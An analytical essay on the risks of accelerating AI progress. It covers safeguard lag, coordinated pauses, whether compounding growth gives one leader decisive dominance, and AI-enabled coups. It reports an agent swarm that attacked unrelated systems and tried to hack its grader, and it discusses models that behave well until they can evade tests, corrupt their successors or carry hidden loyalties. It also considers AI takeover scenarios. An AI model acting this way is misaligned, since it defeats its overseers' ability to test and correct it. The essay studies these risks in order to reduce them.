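Dangers that arrive before the benefits are easier to accept if people have time to deal with them. In the past, people have often had that time. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Thirteen years later governments agreed to cut production of those gases, and the layer has slowly begun to recover.

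The worry about AI is that people won't get thirteen years, or even two. The argument runs like this:

1. Building safeguards, passing laws and understanding new systems all take calendar time.
2. AI progress can speed up without speeding these up equally.
3. Some mistakes are permanent.
4. So above some speed, people can no longer rely on learning from their failures.

The argument needs all three premises. If law and safety research sped up as much as AI did, people would have just as many chances to fix things, only closer together. Fast progress might still do a lot of damage if every mistake were repairable, but people could repair it afterwards. The conclusion also doesn't extend to minor mistakes, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, because people would still learn from those.

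Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The second and third premises are more controversial.

### A safeguard that takes two years

Suppose engineers find a fault in today's AI and need two years to build a safeguard against it. At the old pace, AI makes two years' worth of progress in that time. At twice the old pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, it makes four years' worth, and at five times the old pace it makes ten. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year at the old pace, as Davidson and Houlden assume, it would grow 100-fold, 10,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in these three cases.

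AI may also help build the safeguard. The table shows how far AI has advanced by the time the safeguard is ready, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| Pace of AI progress | AI doesn't help with the safeguard | AI speeds up half of the work | AI speeds up all of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the old pace | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Five times the old pace | 10 | 6 | 2 |

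In the third column, one year of the work is programming and analysis, which speeds up as much as AI progress does. The other year is spent on work that AI can't shorten, such as negotiating, running trials with real users, and waiting for rare failures to show up. At five times the old pace, the safeguard then takes 1.2 years, during which AI makes six years' worth of progress. AI's help narrows the gap, but the gap still grows with the pace unless AI speeds up all of the work, in which case it stays at two years.

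Faster progress matters less if a safeguard keeps working on systems much more advanced than those its makers studied. If a safeguard takes two years to develop and works on systems up to three years more advanced, measured at the old pace of progress, it will be obsolete by the time it is finished once progress exceeds 1.5 times that pace. If AI speeds up half of the development work by the same factor as progress, the threshold rises to 2. Nobody knows how far ahead real safeguards keep working, and it must vary a lot. A physical switch that cuts power to a data centre may last longer than a filter that spots suspicious requests.

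Compounding makes it harder to plan. Suppose progress starts at the old pace but doubles in speed every six months. The first year brings 2.2 years' worth of progress and the second brings 8.7, so the engineers finish almost eleven years behind instead of two. If progress were fast but steady, they could at least have allowed for the speed when they started.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to society with a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 happens in a decade. 80,000 Hours points out that such a decade would span two or three election cycles. The atomic bomb would appear just after the second year, and people would land on the moon less than two and a half years later. Diplomats took 23 years after Hiroshima to agree a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the compressed century they would have to do it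 in a little over two. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after chemists' first warning, which would shrink to 16 months. If it still took thirteen years, it would arrive after 130 years' worth of technological change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the problems they think such a decade would bring. AI might escape human control, or a small group might use it to seize power, since AI workers could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. New weapons might be cheap enough for many people to build. Governments would also have to decide who owns resources in space and whether AI systems have rights, and they might make bad decisions that are hard to reverse. AI could also make it much harder for people to tell what is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think making AI obedient would solve all of this, because a perfectly obedient AI would also serve a dictator.

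The thought experiment probably exaggerates the danger from products that are harmful only when widely used, as refrigerator gases were, because adoption may not speed up nearly as much as invention. It is a better guide to the danger from new weapons, or from an AI that escapes its developer's control.

### Fewer warnings

Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. A company can automate the search for better algorithms, but its managers still have to decide what to do with the results, and the public still has to understand them. Technical safety research might also fall behind. Ord presents this as likely rather than measured, though it fits Chan and colleagues' worry that safety progress is harder to score.

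Ord also thinks that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and AI takes two years at the old pace to go from being able to do noticeable harm to being able to do irreparable harm. Four releases would fall within that range at the old pace, and two at twice the pace. At five times the pace, each model would be two and a half years of old-pace progress beyond the last, so there is a one-in-five chance that none would fall within the range. Even if one did, AI would pass through the range in less than five months. The company could release models more often in smaller steps, but people would then have less time to study each one.

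A mistake could also become permanent through the feedback loop itself. Ord warns that if AI builds its own successors, a single system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all of them. Today, developers have a new chance to correct mistakes each time they train a model, but they would lose that chance if the old model were in charge of the training.

Cunningham and colleagues also discuss effects of speed that have little to do with rogue AI, such as job losses. They cite the view that the "China Shock", the surge of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of work, did more damage because it came quickly. To see why speed might matter, suppose that 4 per cent of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year and AI eventually halves the number of jobs. If this takes 17 years, employers can stop hiring and dismiss no one. If it takes three, they have to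 dismiss more than a third of the original workforce to reach the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect regulators, courts and democratic procedures to lag behind. Political elites might temporarily gain power and use it to capture the institutions that should restrain them. Uneven progress could make this worse, because AI may help least with the messy work of safety and government. They also mention large power gaps between rivals and less time for safeguards, but they don't quantify any of these effects.

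### One critical attempt, or practice first?

People disagree most sharply about whether failures in weaker systems would help much anyway. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that people must solve alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He argued that they could not try again after a failure because everyone would be dead.

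Yudkowsky accepts that people can experiment on weaker systems first, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over. An AI that would lose a fight with humans has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and that reason disappears once it would win. So a long record of good behaviour from weaker systems may be weak evidence of how the first AI able to win would behave.

Christiano replied in the same year that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. He agreed that people can't recover from a critical failure, but disagreed that they can't learn what they need beforehand. He argued that weaker systems will also cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how they do it and test remedies, and that AI will be doing useful safety research well before it can overpower anyone. He conceded, though, that there may be no unmistakable warning, and that the world might respond badly even if there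 were one.

A recent incident gives Christiano's side some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so this is a fairly good example of a dangerous failure that researchers can learn from, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

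Yudkowsky could still be right, because developers might train the agents to stop attacking graders and still not know what a stronger swarm would do once it could get away with more. They also don't have long to find out. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). If he is right, a safeguard that takes two years to develop would arrive 12 to 18 months too late, even if work on it had begun the day his essay was published.

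If Yudkowsky is right, linear growth also leads to a single critical attempt, and people just have longer to prepare for it. The case that compounding leads to a different kind of outcome is stronger on Christiano's more hopeful view, because people could reach safety by correcting their mistakes if progress were slow enough, but run out of time if it were faster.

### Gradual progress without safety

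In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, shortly after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He has long expected AI to improve gradually instead of in one sudden jump, which people sometimes mistake for optimism. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems make the decisions that humans make now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military, which makes a takeover a permanent mistake almost by definition.

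Christiano also sees some risk much sooner. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such an AI, the two estimates imply a roughly 30 per cent chance of takeover within the year, given that one exists by then. He gave the estimates on separate occasions and they may rest on different assumptions, so the 30 per cent figure is only a rough guide to his view.

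None of this requires a sudden jump in capability. Christiano expects AI itself to speed up progress, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. Each model could be only slightly better than the last, and people could still run out of time to correct mistakes because the models come so close together. To practise correcting mistakes, people need both small improvements and enough time between them. Christiano's numbers are personal judgements, and other informed people would give much lower ones. But given his numbers, we can't infer that progress is safe just because it is gradual.

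### Can the defence speed up too?

If AI speeds up research, it should speed up safety research too, and this is more or less the plan. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

Several mediocre safety methods could together offer a good chance of success. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 per cent. However, their failures are probably related, since many methods depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. People also have to know which method worked. And if the AI doing the safety research has the wrong goals, it may produce work that looks convincing but is useless.

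Defence has better prospects where a computer can check the result. AI can find security holes in software and write repairs, and tests can confirm that the repairs work. Even then, hospitals and power companies have to install the repairs. Most defensive work is probably like the "half of the work" column in the table, where AI helps but the gap keeps growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI could help with many of the problems on their list. They object to leaving everything to AI, because some decisions will come before good AI advice is available, and some early choices will be hard to change later.

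### Can institutions act fast in an emergency?

Governments can sometimes act much faster in a crisis. In 2008 the US Congress approved a $700 billion rescue for the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. In 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. New vaccines had typically taken around ten years. So the two years in the example aren't fixed, and the first premise is weaker than it looks if it relies on how slowly governments act in ordinary times.

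But the financial crisis and the pandemic were obvious to everyone. If AI progresses so fast that it skips moderately harmful systems, as Ord fears, legislators may not get a warning like the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Designing the vaccine also took almost none of the eleven months, and a better designer could not have shortened the rest by much. Governments had decades of vaccine research to draw on, while nobody has yet controlled an AI that is smarter than people.

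There are signs that political opposition to AI can build quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The Trump administration, which had favoured leaving AI companies alone, also reacted to the release of Claude Mythos. Cunningham and colleagues think such political barriers could stop an acceleration, though cancelling data centres would do little to slow a software explosion on existing chips. Residents may also object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, rather than to allow more time for safety research.

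### Can developers slow down?

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Over the previous few months, he had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI's capabilities. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His second is the OpenAI incident, which he thinks every leading company should treat as its own.

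He isn't asking companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that they take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic commits to this alone, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
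3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment. Like Christiano, he expects practice with current models to help with much stronger ones. If current models don't reveal how those will behave, an extra year would help much less.

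The safeguard example also suggests that slowing down now could achieve more than it would have in 2023. If AI can do half of the work five times as fast but companies hold AI progress to the old pace, the safeguard takes 1.2 years to build, and AI makes only 1.2 years' worth of progress. That is better than any figure in the table. Companies would have to use their best AI for safety but not to speed up AI development, which would be hard under commercial pressure.

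Many people in the industry say they want something similar. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that the workers had asked Washington to help plan a slowdown. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*).

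Others want stronger measures than Amodei does. Christiano thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Patel reports that he worries China might otherwise steal the technology partway through an intelligence explosion. With a rival that close behind, American companies would have to keep going, however badly their models were behaving. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would have the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Ord's suggestions include limits on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at set levels.

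The main obstacle is that each company would prefer its rivals to slow down first. Anthropic has warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, according to Olson and Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal*. Better algorithms are probably even easier to hide, because a company can develop them without building anything visible by satellite. China's first response was to call the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

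Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't impose any. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. This is a reason to want the first step written into law, though it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere or that his plan is bad.

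Agreeing to slow down also takes time. If AI is advancing at five times its old pace, and companies and governments need three months to negotiate a pause after a dangerous discovery, AI makes what used to be 15 months of progress before they agree. They could avoid most of that delay by settling the terms beforehand. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme for leading developers in *Coordinated pausing*. Whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the others, who pause related work too. They resume only once they have adequate safeguards. The scheme works only if the tests catch the danger, so a model that behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving would not trigger a pause.

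## Does compounding turn a small lead into dominance?

The growth law determines how much a company gains by continuing while its rivals pause. Suppose each of the three AI programmes in the first example has a follower that reaches the same level of capability half a unit of time later. The table shows how many times as capable the leader is as its follower.

| Follower's time | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential (p = 2) |
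|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 4.4 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 6.0 |

Each of the three leaders starts with about 1.1 times its rival's capability and stays half a unit of time ahead. Under linear growth, the relative lead shrinks. Exponential growth, which is ordinary compounding, keeps it constant, and only faster-than-exponential growth widens it.

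In general, the leader is ahead by the amount it grows over the length of its lead. A six-month lead amounts to one doubling if capability doubles every six months, and six doublings (a factor of 64) if it doubles every month. So a lead of the same length can become a larger advantage without growth approaching a singularity. If growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a steeper exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises during the speed-up and then stays at its new level.

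The p = 2 curve is an extreme case. With smaller exponents, the same head start takes much longer to become a sixfold lead.

| Growth exponent (p) | Follower's own improvement by the time the leader is six times ahead |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8-fold |
| 1.4 | About 600-fold |
| 1.2 | About 770,000-fold |
| 1.1 | More than a trillionfold |

Several estimates of the returns to software research are around 1.4, which is compatible with an exponent of either 1.4 or 1.2, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 1.2, software would have to improve nearly a millionfold before the explosion made much difference to who was ahead. Davidson and Houlden's most pessimistic guess is that software reaches its limits after about a millionfold improvement, so an explosion this mild could end before then.

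This assumes that the follower, on reaching a given level, improves as fast as the leader did there. But a leader with more chips may improve faster. If two programmes start level and grow exponentially at rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the faster one is 7.4 times as capable after 20 units of time, and the ratio keeps rising. Under linear growth at the same rates, the ratio is 1.7 and stays below 2. Ordinary compounding can therefore turn a lasting difference in growth rates into dominance, but not a head start alone.

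A ceiling on capability lets the follower catch up. If progress on the p = 2 curve stopped at 100, the leader would be 11 times as capable as the follower when it got there, but the follower would also reach 100 half a unit of time later. A company that reached the ceiling six months before its rivals would have those six months to do something they couldn't undo.

### How big a lead is decisive?

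Bostrom calls a strategic advantage decisive if it would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The holder might be a government, a company or an AI, and might choose not to use the advantage. No particular ratio of capabilities guarantees a decisive advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either country because both have nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power, whoever leads in AI would probably need technology that could find and disable its weapons, or a way to win without provoking their use.

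Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate from history how large a lead is needed for dominance. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years. Technology companies are often that far ahead of their competitors. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single project would gain the ability to take over, even if progress was gradual and many projects took part.

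He later withdrew a central step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, which puts the leader a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

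Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

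Even with this correction, Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to dominate. Acceleration favours the leader if the leader's own secret work causes much of it, as it would in a software explosion inside one company. Speeding up the whole field does not by itself give the leader an advantage.

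### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

His main argument starts from the fact that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth may become faster than exponential. Suppose one economy is 50 per cent bigger than another and both follow the same growth path. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, the bigger one is 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven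 doublings, so the leader is 128 times as big as the other and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and he finds it plausible that a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

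No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Davidson imagines that ending trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if output were doubling every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months, so it might accept the loss. It could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw gradually.

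Other countries might refuse to join such a bloc because they foresee that some of its members could later split off and outgrow the rest. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together anyway, and a single country's government could forbid part of its economy from breaking away.

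Davidson also describes how a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody has claimed the rest. If a country produced 90 per cent of world output because its technology was better, the others would catch up when technology reached its limits, unless the country had already taken 90 per cent of the resources in the solar system. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take nearly everything, since its rivals would see the danger and might claim their own share.

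Davidson even considers whether a single company could come to own more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose it has $1 trillion of machines and factories, the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and it keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine months. If its machines could copy themselves every month, nine doublings would turn its $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally thought this scenario unlikely because he expected the initial doubling time to be closer to a year. He now considers it more plausible, because the relevant starting point is the more advanced AI that exists after a software explosion.

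### Can followers copy fast enough?

Davidson finds the objection that laggards can copy the leader most persuasive. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced one. A laggard can also buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works, or rent access to an AI model and train its own model on the answers.

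A government that wanted its country to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales abroad. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably succeed, but only with a well-coordinated effort, and he doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to make one by default. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. He leaves open whether copying would stop even this from working.

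Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research, because people will still do them at a human pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but it was trying to do so across an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI company may only need to keep its secrets for a few years or even months.

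How well followers can keep up by copying the leader depends on what AI they have. If research goes 100 times as fast and people need a year to copy a product, the leader makes a century of progress at the old pace during that year. If the followers have AI that speeds up copying just as much, they need less than four days. Followers with weaker AI would fall in between. Companies currently sell access to models close to their best, which helps foreign customers keep up, but a company in a software explosion might stop selling that access.

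Rivals can also pool their research or refuse to supply what the leader needs. Kokotajlo thinks pooling research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because much AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Faster progress would also leave a coalition less time to form, which gives rivals a reason to act early, perhaps by sabotage or force. A country could therefore provoke a conflict just by appearing to be on course for dominance.

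### One project against the world

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether one project could outpace everyone else. They argued it out on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and again on a stage in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence.)

Hanson sees intelligence as many separate skills, each needing its own improvements, so a project could not improve all of it in one place. To take over, a small project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and any feedback from better software would help its competitors too. If it kept its discoveries secret, it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compares expecting such a takeover to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and picturing one blacksmith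 building an industry for himself. Hanson (2023), *What are reasonable AI fears?*, observes that large sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. The combination would be very rare if the three were independent, but a reader pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself might produce both.

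Yudkowsky accepted much of the economic reasoning. In his 2013 paper, he argued that the country with the most knowledge doesn't get further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at 3, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Early humans, however, left chimpanzees behind because chimpanzees couldn't acquire humans' genetic improvements. Yudkowsky thought AI projects might resemble species more than countries if they kept their research secret and their systems were too different to exchange improvements. A spurt near the end could then turn a seven-day lead into a gap that rivals couldn't close.

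He also thought that large enough returns would produce a single winner almost regardless of anything else. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up would be very unlikely to reach it too in the same five seconds. But he conceded that chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared code, and that a world of many competing AIs was possible.

Developments since then don't clearly favour either Yudkowsky or Hanson. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Yudkowsky greatly underrated computing power, which has mattered about as much as algorithms. That makes it hard for a small project to overtake the world unnoticed. But companies have improved many skills at once by training general models, which fits poorly with Hanson's view that people must improve skills one by one. A few companies with enormous budgets now do most of the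 leading work and keep much of it secret. One of them would need a much smaller advantage to pull ahead than the small project Hanson had in mind.

### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American companies were close together in the spring. In May, Epoch AI published ECI scores of 159, 157, 156 and 155 for the best listed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The uncertainty in each score is bigger than the differences between them, so the order is doubtful. The scores also leave out unreleased models. METR's later estimate of the speed-up was higher for Anthropic alone than for all developers together, which could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, although METR suggested other explanations.

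Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly others catch up. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI calculated that open models were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed models from January to late May 2026, up from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counts an open model as caught up when the difference is no longer statistically significant. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch warns that the true gap may be bigger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

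The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a September finding that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

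There is no clear trend in the size of the lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were within about 3 per cent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. However, China Daily is state-owned, and a percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of how long it takes to catch up. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the gap to widen, leaving Chinese models as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on training with rivals' outputs.

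Some of the disagreement may come from when people measure. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which one company finds a new approach, such as reasoning models, and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The gap will appear to be widening if people measure it soon after a jump, and closing if they measure it late in the cycle.

The followers have kept up with far less computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. He thinks that training on the outputs of leading models lets followers use several times less compute, and that copying published or leaked ideas helps less, since leaders copy too. He doubts that these methods can fully make up for a tenfold difference. Even a follower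 that understood a new model immediately might need three months to train its own.

The lag has nevertheless stayed at a few months, which is fairly good evidence that copying works at today's pace but much weaker evidence that it would work during an explosion. Ho expects leading companies to widen the gap in capability if they use more of the best AI in their own research, even if the gap in computing power stays the same. They could also keep their strongest models to themselves, which would deprive followers of outputs to train on. China's many competing developers give it some protection against any one of them falling behind. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies but dozens of strong Chinese ones. But if the decisive input is a very large supply of chips, dozens of companies with a few chips each may not be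 able to keep up.

The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. If AI improves at twice the old pace, a four-month lag equals eight months of progress at the old pace, and at ten times the pace it equals more than three years. All three curves in the first table have a constant lag in time, so finding out whether the leaders are pulling away also requires measuring what the followers' models still can't do.

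### Seizing power from inside

A group could also become dominant by taking over a government that is already powerful. Kokotajlo points out that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company gaining control of the United States government with AI's help, through lobbying and activism rather than war. This would probably happen after the company's own AI had taken control of the company.

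*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines how people might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace disobedient soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to him, so that military robots built on them pass every safety test and later take part in a coup. Officials or executives might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

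Faster progress affects these dangers differently. Obedient robot soldiers would be dangerous however fast AI improved, once the army had enough of them. Secret loyalties could spread faster in an intelligence explosion, because a disloyal model might help train its successors before anyone inspected it. The danger from exclusive access depends most on speed. If a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, its staff are three months of progress ahead of everyone else at the old pace. If ten years of progress happen in one year, the same delay puts them two and a half years of progress ahead, and the police, the courts and rival companies have nothing comparable to stop them with.

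A coup could also remove the main obstacle to outgrowing the world. Davidson doubts that a democracy would block enough profitable trade to keep its technology from spreading, but a small group that ran the government and the economy with obedient AI could order that trade blocked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to check their models for secret loyalties and give several independent parties access to the strongest systems. Wider access makes it harder to keep secrets from foreign rivals, so a government that cares only about its lead over other countries may restrict access to a handful of people and make a coup at home easier.

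## Could steady, linear progress lead to the same outcomes?

Robot soldiers that obey one person are a danger even without compounding growth. Steady progress could also bring other dangerous changes in kind, either abruptly, by crossing a threshold, or so slowly that nobody stops them.

### Crossing a threshold

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version in 1997. Computers' chess ratings had been rising roughly in a straight line for years. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

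expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the machine's rating minus the champion's. Suppose the machine starts 400 points behind and gains 50 points a year, while the champion's rating stays the same.

| Year | Rating difference | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | −1,200 | 0.1% |
| 0 | −400 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 91% |
| 32 | +1,200 | 99.9% |

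The machine's score rises by 9 percentage points in the sixteen years before year 0, by 82 in the next sixteen, and by 9 in the sixteen after that. Someone who saw only the scores would think that progress had suddenly sped up and then stopped.

The machine draws level with the champion in year 8 whichever scale we use. The change looks more sudden when the threshold is narrower or progress is faster. Here the threshold is 800 points wide and the machine gains 50 points a year, so crossing it takes 16 years. At 100 points a year it would take eight years, with progress still linear.

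Other thresholds are narrower, such as the point at which a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine that does the same job costs $50, falling by $2 a year. The machine saves its owner nothing for the first ten years, then saves money on every hour of work. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, applies this idea to AI in his essay *Horses* (2025). Engines improved steadily for about two centuries, and horses remained in wide use for most of that time. Railways even created work for them, hauling goods to and from stations. Then the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around the First World War to about 3 million in 1960. The decline still took more than 40 years, because farmers didn't all buy tractors as soon as they were worth buying.

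Computer security has thresholds too, because an attacker who completes most of a break-in may gain nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute has a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of ten attempts. If a model had to pass 32 independent steps, raising its success rate on each from 90 to 99 per cent would raise its chance of finishing from 3 to 72 per cent.

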